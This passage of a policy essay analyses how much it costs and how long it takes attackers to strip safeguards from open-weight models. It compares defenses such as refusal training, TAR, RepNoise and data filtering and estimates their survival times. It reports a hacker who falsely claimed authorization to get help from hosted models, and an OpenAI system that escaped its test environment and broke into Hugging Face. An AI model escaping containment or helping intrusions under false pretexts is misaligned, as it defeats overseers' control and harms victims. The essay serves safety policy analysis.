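A k of 1 is the natural starting assumption. The computing needed for one training step rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If the attacker needs the same number of steps and each uses the same amount of text, the cost rises in proportion too. k would be above 1 only if larger models needed more fine-tuning. The essay predicted the opposite for many safeguards, because larger models learn more from each example and are better at inferring missing knowledge from related material. Nobody seemed to have published measurements when it appeared.

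Maiwald and colleagues have since measured what it costs to recover a protein model's ability to fill in hidden parts of viral proteins. Their results for models between 650 million and 3 billion weights imply a k of roughly 0.7 to 1.2. Applied to the $200 starting point, that range gives about $1,100 to $2,900 at 70 billion weights and $6,000 to $41,000 at 700 billion. A filtered model with 700 billion weights might therefore meet the three-year target if costs fall slowly, but one with 70 billion would not.

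These projections are too uncertain to plan a release around. They extend a trend between two protein models to a language model more than 200 times as large as the bigger one. The cost for the bigger protein model is also imprecise, because Maiwald and colleagues scored its recovery at only four points. Other results from the same study differ. Between 150 million and 650 million weights, k was about 1.5 to 1.9, so the growth may be slowing as models get larger. For predicting the effects of mutations, k was 0.9 to 1.6 over the two largest sizes. The researchers also gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while language model developers usually give larger models more.

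The same calculation for the medical language models that Glarou and Jaggi trained suggests that the choice of safeguard matters more than size. From their smallest model to their largest, k is about 0.9 for filtering alone and about 1.8 for filtering combined with suppression during pretraining. An exponent of 1.8, if it held for larger models, would be enough to meet the lower target at 700 billion weights and roughly enough to meet the higher one, but too low to meet either at 70 billion. Their costs also started at a fraction of a cent, and their largest model had only about 1 billion weights.

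### Who wants the safeguards off

The attacker with exactly $10,000 is an assumption that simplifies the calculation. Real attackers differ in their goals, abilities and budgets, so a price that stops one kind may not matter to another.

Hobbyists want a model that will play any role or discuss any subject, or they enjoy the technical challenge. Few of them would pay $1,200 to alter a large model, but they can download one that somebody else has altered. Hobbyists probably supply many of these models themselves, since most accounts that publish altered models have published only one. A higher circumvention cost affects hobbyists mainly by leaving fewer altered models to download.

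For criminals seeking a profit, $1,200 is a small expense. At the prices Caballero and colleagues recorded in 2011, it would have paid to install malware on roughly 7,000 to 12,000 computers in the United States or Britain. Criminals also compare an altered model with alternatives such as hosted models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He wasn't an expert, and he left his résumé on a computer he was using to launch attacks. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

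Removing safeguards from an open-weight model would have gained this hacker little, because he already got nearly everything he wanted from hosted ones. The companies behind the two models could have closed his accounts, though, a risk that someone with a private copy avoids. Uren argues that a model without information about the user's intent cannot distinguish criminal hacking from authorized security work. He does not conclude that safeguards are ineffective, but he does argue that governments should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack.

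Capable groups, such as intelligence services and the best-funded criminal organizations, have the skill to remove a safeguard and can afford any price in the table. Some could train their own model. They are the least likely to publish the result. Weight-level safeguards therefore matter most against people with a harmful purpose and some skill who can't pay for removal or find a shared copy.

### When the person blocked is a defender

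Security teams may have good reasons to want safeguards off, because they study the material that attackers produce. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the site that hosts many of the altered models, found that an AI agent had broken into some of its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first gave leading hosted models a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

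Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped the company reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen passwords and keys in the log outside the company. Hugging Face recommends that other organizations choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

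The intruder was an OpenAI system. According to Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm*, OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals to measure how much damage the models could do, and they escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders, but it doesn't show how often attackers benefit from open weights, because the intruder wasn't a published model that a criminal had stripped of its refusals.

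In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng called the episode a clear example of open models making cyber defense easier. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI considers that overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defenses. Hugging Face also has skilled engineers and powerful computers, so its experience is a poor guide to how a hospital would fare.

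Hosted models can serve defenders too if the provider checks who is asking. Anthropic gave trusted security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that those teams found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was setting up a similar program for selected security partners before it published GLM-5.3. But a team using such a program still has to send its data to another company, which Hugging Face was glad to avoid.

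The episode also shows another drawback of tamper-resistant safeguards. GLM-5.2 was useful because it didn't refuse to read attack commands. If its developer had trained it to refuse and made the refusal hard to remove, the investigators would have had to break the safeguard or find another model. Breaking it would have made them attackers in the field's terms. A safeguard in the weights can't check whether the person running the model works for the victim or the intruder, so a stronger safeguard blocks more people on both sides.

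### How much removal adds

An attacker gains from removing a safeguard only if the altered model then does something the attacker couldn't otherwise get done. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They found that the gap widens as models get larger, based on tests of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap is narrow in small models, however often they refuse, because they have little dangerous capability to unlock.

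Larger models may not be safer just because they cost more to attack. If the benefit to the attacker also grows with size, attackers will be willing to spend more. A safeguard that costs $27,000 to break might be enough for a model slightly better than a search engine, but far too weak for one that can find unknown flaws in a web browser.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure directly what an attacker could gain from it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which goes further than removing refusals because it also adds skill. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to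 the biology capabilities already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Like Thinking Machines Lab's later test of Inkling, this one assumes that the safeguards will fail. Such tests can still miss attack methods that did not exist when the developer ran the test. They also compare a model with other open models, so if each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models can become much more dangerous without any of them failing the test.

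Some models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web reports that SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

GLM-5.2 did have some safeguards. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the model 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws without the openly malicious wording. Removing its refusals would therefore have mainly helped users who stated a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions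 than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

GLM-5.2's limited ability was probably the larger obstacle to attackers. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular gave the model open-ended research problems on realistic targets. It made relevant progress but solved none of them. AISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 before stalling, even though the network had no active defenders.

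GLM-5.3 overcame some of these limits about two months later. In one of Anthropic's tests, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.2 scored zero, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 6 percent. Vonk also describes how an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. An attacker could now spend about $1,200 to unlock abilities that GLM-5.2 lacked.

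On October 6, 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He thinks this weakens the case for banning such models. The absence of known attacks is some evidence for his view, since many people expected them. But a month is a short time, and victims rarely learn which model an intruder used. Hugging Face had the intruder's full log and still did not know which model the intruder had used when it published its disclosure.

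### Whether small costs and other barriers are enough

A simple safeguard can still stop casual misuse. Someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse may give up when the model refuses, particularly if the model is too large to run at home and they don't know where to find an altered copy. This is a good reason for developers to keep applying refusal training, but a weaker one for adding tamper resistance, because casual users don't tamper with the model and an ordinary refusal already stops them.

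Other barriers may matter more than the safeguard, especially in biology. Retraining a filtered model takes suitable data, which O'Brien and colleagues thought might cost tens of thousands of dollars, and somebody then has to do the laboratory work. According to the essay, the other costs of producing a biological weapon may exclude poor attackers more effectively than the cost of computing does, and anyone who can pay them is unlikely to give up over a $10,000 computing bill. If the laboratory work costs $200,000 (an invented figure), raising the cost of circumventing the safeguard from $200 to $27,000 increases the total by only about 13 percent.

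A safeguard could still be worth more than the price of breaking it suggests if it withholds expertise that money can't easily buy. An attacker with a laboratory but no experienced virologist might need exactly the help that the model refuses to give. But a model can also supply the expertise needed to break its safeguards. AI companies are trying to build models that can do AI research, and according to the essay, an attacker with a capable agent will no longer need to know how to fine-tune a model. The hacker in Addis Ababa already relied on AI for skills he lacked. Once agents can do this work well, computing and data will make up most of the remaining cost of circumvention.

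Cyberattacks have no equivalent of laboratory work. An attacker can test a program minutes after the model writes it and ask for a better version if it fails. The relevant data are mostly ordinary code and published descriptions of flaws, which are free, and filtering them out works poorly. An intruder still has to get past the victim's defenses, but the model's safeguard is a larger share of the total barrier than it is when an attack requires a laboratory. Removing the safeguard from GLM-5.3 cost about $1,200.

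## How long weight-level defenses can be expected to last

A safeguard that is easy to break once someone finds the method still gains time until then. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* treats gaining time as the main use of safeguards on open weights and assumes, for the sake of calculation, that three years would be enough to put other defenses in place. Past defenses suggest that safeguards will last much less than three years. If a new defense against fine-tuning attracts enough attention for other researchers to test it, someone will probably show publicly within about two to nine months that it fails. This estimate rests on only four defenses and on debatable choices about how to count them.

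### Three clocks

People who ask how long a safeguard lasts may mean the time until someone first breaks it, the effort each later attack takes, or the time until people with no special skill can get around it. Unskilled people can usually do this because somebody has written a program that does it or posted an altered model.

Simon Lermen and colleagues had undone Llama 2's refusal training by October 2023, three months after its release, but altered models multiplied only after November 2025, once free software had automated the work. People without the skill to do it by hand therefore waited about two years, unless somebody else had already altered the model they wanted. With GLM-5.3, in August 2026, they waited days. The long delay was the time it took for the method of attack to become easy to use, so developers don't get it again when they rely on a safeguard that people already know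 how to remove.

The largest models' hardware requirements delay unskilled users a little longer. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

Nobody knows how long unskilled people would take to break defenses such as TAR and RepNoise. Academic groups applied these defenses to small research models, which hobbyists and criminals have little reason to attack. Researchers have measured the effort per attack, but large measured differences may matter little in practice. Zloczower and colleagues cite an observation, from earlier work on fooling classifiers, that few realistic attackers would be able to run 100 iterations of an attack but not 1,000.

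### The cases side by side

The table gives the survival time of each main case, as far as the dates allow.

| Defense | Introduced | First public failure | Interval | Could the defender repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's CAPTCHA | 2002 | April 2008 | about six years, over several versions | yes, for every visitor |
| reCAPTCHA's image grids | December 2014 | 2016 | one to two years | yes, for every visitor |
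| Antivirus signature for one exact file | 2010 | when distributors next repackaged the file | at most 11 days on average | yes, by an update |
| Refusal training in Llama 2 | July 2023 | October 2023 | about three months | only in later models |
| Refusal training in GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | within days | days | only in later models |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | December 2024 | about seven months | only in later models |
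| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | about four months | only in later models |
| Deep Ignorance (data filtering) | August 2025 | disputed; a challenge in October 2026 | 14 months to the challenge | only in later models |
| SpecDef | February 2026 | February 2026, in the same paper | none | only in later models |
| DETER (filtering with suppression) | November 2026 | no outside test yet | unfinished | only in later models |

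Some of these dates are matters of judgment. TAR's survival time could be counted as zero, because Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged "varying robustness" to some kinds of fine-tuning when they introduced it, and some of their own attacks succeeded. The table uses December 2024 because Qi and colleagues showed then that the broader claim of durability did not hold.

It is harder to say when, or whether, the filter in Deep Ignorance failed. O'Brien and colleagues reported from the start how much retraining their filtered models had withstood. That amount takes little compute, so someone who expected the filter to make retraining impractical for attackers could say that it failed on the day of publication. Rosati and colleagues challenged the filter's advantage in October 2026, but they say that their challenge applies only to their own runs and training budget. Someone who expected filtering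 to slow attackers somewhat could therefore say that it hasn't failed yet.

SpecDef's survival time is zero because Rosati and colleagues published its limit together with the defense. Few developers do this. If more did, the table would contain more zeros, even though the defenses would be no worse.

TAR also shows that a repair after release achieves little. According to their project page, Tamirisa and colleagues published the first models on August 7, 2024, and replaced the biosecurity model on October 14 after finding the error in their data. They asked people to use the new model for evaluations. Researchers will do that, but an attacker who had downloaded both would choose the one with weaker safeguards.

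The table leaves out the six defenses that Zloczower and colleagues tested in May 2026. The oldest dates from 2024, so they lasted about two years at most, and somebody else may have broken them earlier.

### From the cases to a range

Suppose that a defense has the same chance of failing in every month after publication. The time by which half of all such defenses will have failed is then

m = 0.69 × T / d,

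where T is the total number of months over which people could have attacked the defenses, d is the number that failed, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A defense that hasn't failed adds months to T but nothing to d. Only RepNoise, TAR, Deep Ignorance and SpecDef are suitable for this calculation, because each claimed some resistance to fine-tuning and has either an outside test or a proved limit. The result depends on how one counts the last two.

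| Way of counting | Failures (d) | Months (T) | Half fail within (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance still stands after 16 months; SpecDef left out | 2 | 27 | about 9 months |
| Deep Ignorance failed after 14 months; SpecDef left out | 3 | 25 | about 6 months |
| Deep Ignorance failed after 14 months; SpecDef failed at once | 4 | 25 | about 4 months |
| Both failed at once | 4 | 11 | about 2 months |

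The range of two to nine months reflects only the choice of what to count, and chance adds much more uncertainty. With three failures in 25 months, the standard 95 percent interval for m runs from about two months to more than two years. The assumption of a constant monthly risk is also crude, since interest in a defense is probably highest soon after publication, and a defense that survives its first year may simply have been forgotten.

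The estimate doesn't apply to ordinary refusal training, because people already know how to remove it when a new model comes out. On a popular model, a developer should expect refusal training to last days.

### Which way the estimate is likely to be wrong

A defense that nobody has attacked provides no evidence of how it would fare under attack, so counting it as a survivor would inflate the estimate. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses and tested six of them. Qi and colleagues tested two others, which leaves seven that neither group tested. If each of the seven had been public for a year (an invented figure), including them would add 84 months to T and nothing to d, and the six-month estimate would rise to about 25 months. Statisticians call such unbroken defenses censored observations, and they are useful only if the defenses were at real risk of failing during the period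 observed.

Glarou and Jaggi published DETER, the newest case of this kind, in November 2026, so outsiders have had only weeks to test it. They don't yet know whether another attack would need even less fine-tuning than the small amount Glarou and Jaggi measured.

Researchers also tend to attack prominent defenses. TAR claimed more than earlier defenses and received a thorough outside test within four months, whereas a defense with modest claims may go years without one. The four defenses in the calculation are all fairly well known, so they probably failed sooner than an average defense would. But they are the better guide for a developer about to release a popular model, because a safeguard on a model with millions of downloads would attract far more attention than any academic paper has.

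The estimate is too short as a forecast of harm. When Rosati and colleagues raise a model's score on a set of multiple-choice questions, that doesn't enable anyone to make a weapon, and a criminal could take much longer to benefit. But defenses could also fail sooner than estimated, because the table can't include private successes, and a state with a good research team might break a defense months before any academic does.

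The four cases aren't independent either. Domenic Rosati helped develop RepNoise and SpecDef and led the challenge to Deep Ignorance, so much of the table reflects one researcher's interests. Standards for failure also vary. Hossain and colleagues write that the field has a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation because studies differ in their attacks, threat models and measures. Some of the gap between four months and fourteen therefore comes from differences in what the testers looked for.

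Human researchers took weeks or months to find the failures of 2024. AI agents like those O'Brien now uses could re-test a new defense much faster than Qi's team could, which should shorten the time that defenses last. Developers who use the same agents before release could also find more of the failures while they can still withhold the weights.

### Two longer records

Four cases are too few to rely on, so we can compare them with fields that have more history. Since the 2010s, researchers have proposed many defenses against inputs designed to fool a machine-learning model, and other researchers have periodically tested those defenses in batches. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one conference and defeated six fully and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020)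 defeated all 13 that it examined, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) defeated all 12 of the language-model defenses that it examined.

In total, 32 of 34 defenses failed at least partly. This supports the view that most new defenses fail once skilled people seriously attack them, but it gives little indication of how long that takes, because the timing depended on when somebody decided to write a review. The testers also chose which defenses to examine and may have preferred those that looked weak. The defenses protected models against unusual inputs, which may well be easier than protecting weights against retraining, because the attacker in most of those tests could not change the model.

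The two defenses that held in 2018 both trained the model on examples of attacks. That is somewhat encouraging for methods like TAR, which also train against a simulated attacker, although neither 2018 defense made the model fully secure.

Copy protection on PC games is closer to the case of model weights, because the game is on the player's computer, where a cracker (someone who removes the protection) can work on it in private. Denuvo, which many publishers use, protected *Rise of the Tomb Raider* for about six months after its release in January 2016. A year later, crackers broke the protection on *Resident Evil 7* in five days. Protection on individual games has thus lasted from days to months, much like safeguards in weights, even though Denuvo is a commercial product with full-time engineers.

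*Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games* (Volckmann, 2024) estimates what such a delay is worth, based on a study of 86 games. When crackers broke the protection in the first week, publishers lost about 20 percent of their revenue on average. When it held for at least 12 weeks, they lost almost nothing, because most sales come soon after release.

A defense that always fails eventually can still be worth using if what it protects loses value quickly. A publisher can also be content with protecting most of its sales. A safeguard against help with biological weapons has to meet a higher standard, because a single successful attacker could do enormous damage and the knowledge is just as dangerous a year later.

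### Where the comparisons mislead

CAPTCHAs and antivirus software are too optimistic as comparisons for weight-level defenses, because their defenders could keep releasing new versions. Denuvo is also somewhat too optimistic, because its makers can change the protection for the next game after a crack, and attackers have to crack each new game separately to get it. A better safeguard on the next model doesn't protect a model that has already been released.

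Data filtering may last longer than the same histories suggest. CAPTCHAs, copy protection for games and refusal training all guard something that is already there, whereas a well-filtered model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants. None of the 32 broken defenses or the cracked games worked this way. This difference probably helps explain why Deep Ignorance has the longest interval of the four defenses in the calculation.

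One filtered language model is too little evidence for a separate estimate, though, and survival time means less for filtering than for other defenses because there may never be a day on which a filter breaks. Anyone with the right data can start retraining the model on the day of release, so the protection is the cost of the data and computing. For the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied, both were so cheap that filtering gained almost no time.

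### How long is long enough

A safeguard stops being useful once attackers can get an equally capable model without one, so how long it stays useful depends on how quickly other developers publish such models. A common measure of that pace is the lag between open and closed models, which is how long ago the best closed model had the same ability as today's best open model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the lag, dated December 3, 2026, using a single scale that combines several tests. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. Other flagship open-weight releases since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind at launch.

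Most other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones. The US government's CAISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | overall ability | about 3 months |
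| Epoch AI, May 2026 | overall ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | overall ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | overall ability | about 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
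| *How far behind are open models* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers of open models may tune them to well-known tests, which could explain the gap between public and private benchmarks. If so, the true lag is longer than most of these figures. None of the estimates covers biology, where a safeguard might matter most. Companies may also have had stronger models in private for some time, as Raschka points out, but attackers can't download those.

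Suppose a developer released open weights as capable as the best closed model on the day the closed model appeared. Open models usually lag closed ones by three to seven months, so an attacker who couldn't break the safeguard would have to wait about that long for another developer to release comparable weights. A defense that held for two to nine months would cover much of that wait, and possibly all of it. By this standard, today's defenses last almost long enough, but only if the other model is unprotected and nobody breaks the safeguard in private.

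Most developers of open models aren't in that position, however, because a better open model already exists. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on December 1, 2026. Raschka gives it a score of 323, the best for an American open-weight model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, had already been available for almost four weeks. An attacker who wanted general ability had no need to break any safeguard in Ergo. Moonshot had removed some hacking-related data from Kimi's later training, so a safeguard in Ergo could still have been of some use against hacking. Only the developer of the leading open model, or of one that leads in a particular dangerous field, gains much from a safeguard that lasts.

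AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A weight-level defense would extend that time. If comparable open weights arrive four to seven months after the closed model and their safeguards hold for another two to nine months, defenders have six to 16 months. How much they can do in that time depends on how quickly their fixes reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

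The essay on biological risk supposes a period of three years, which is four times the top of the estimated range and 18 times the bottom. A better defense on one model wouldn't be enough to provide three years of protection, because by then many other developers will have published equally capable models. They would all have to use defenses of similar strength, whether by choice or because governments required it. The essay calls this a single-defector problem, because one capable developer who declined would give attackers a model to use instead.
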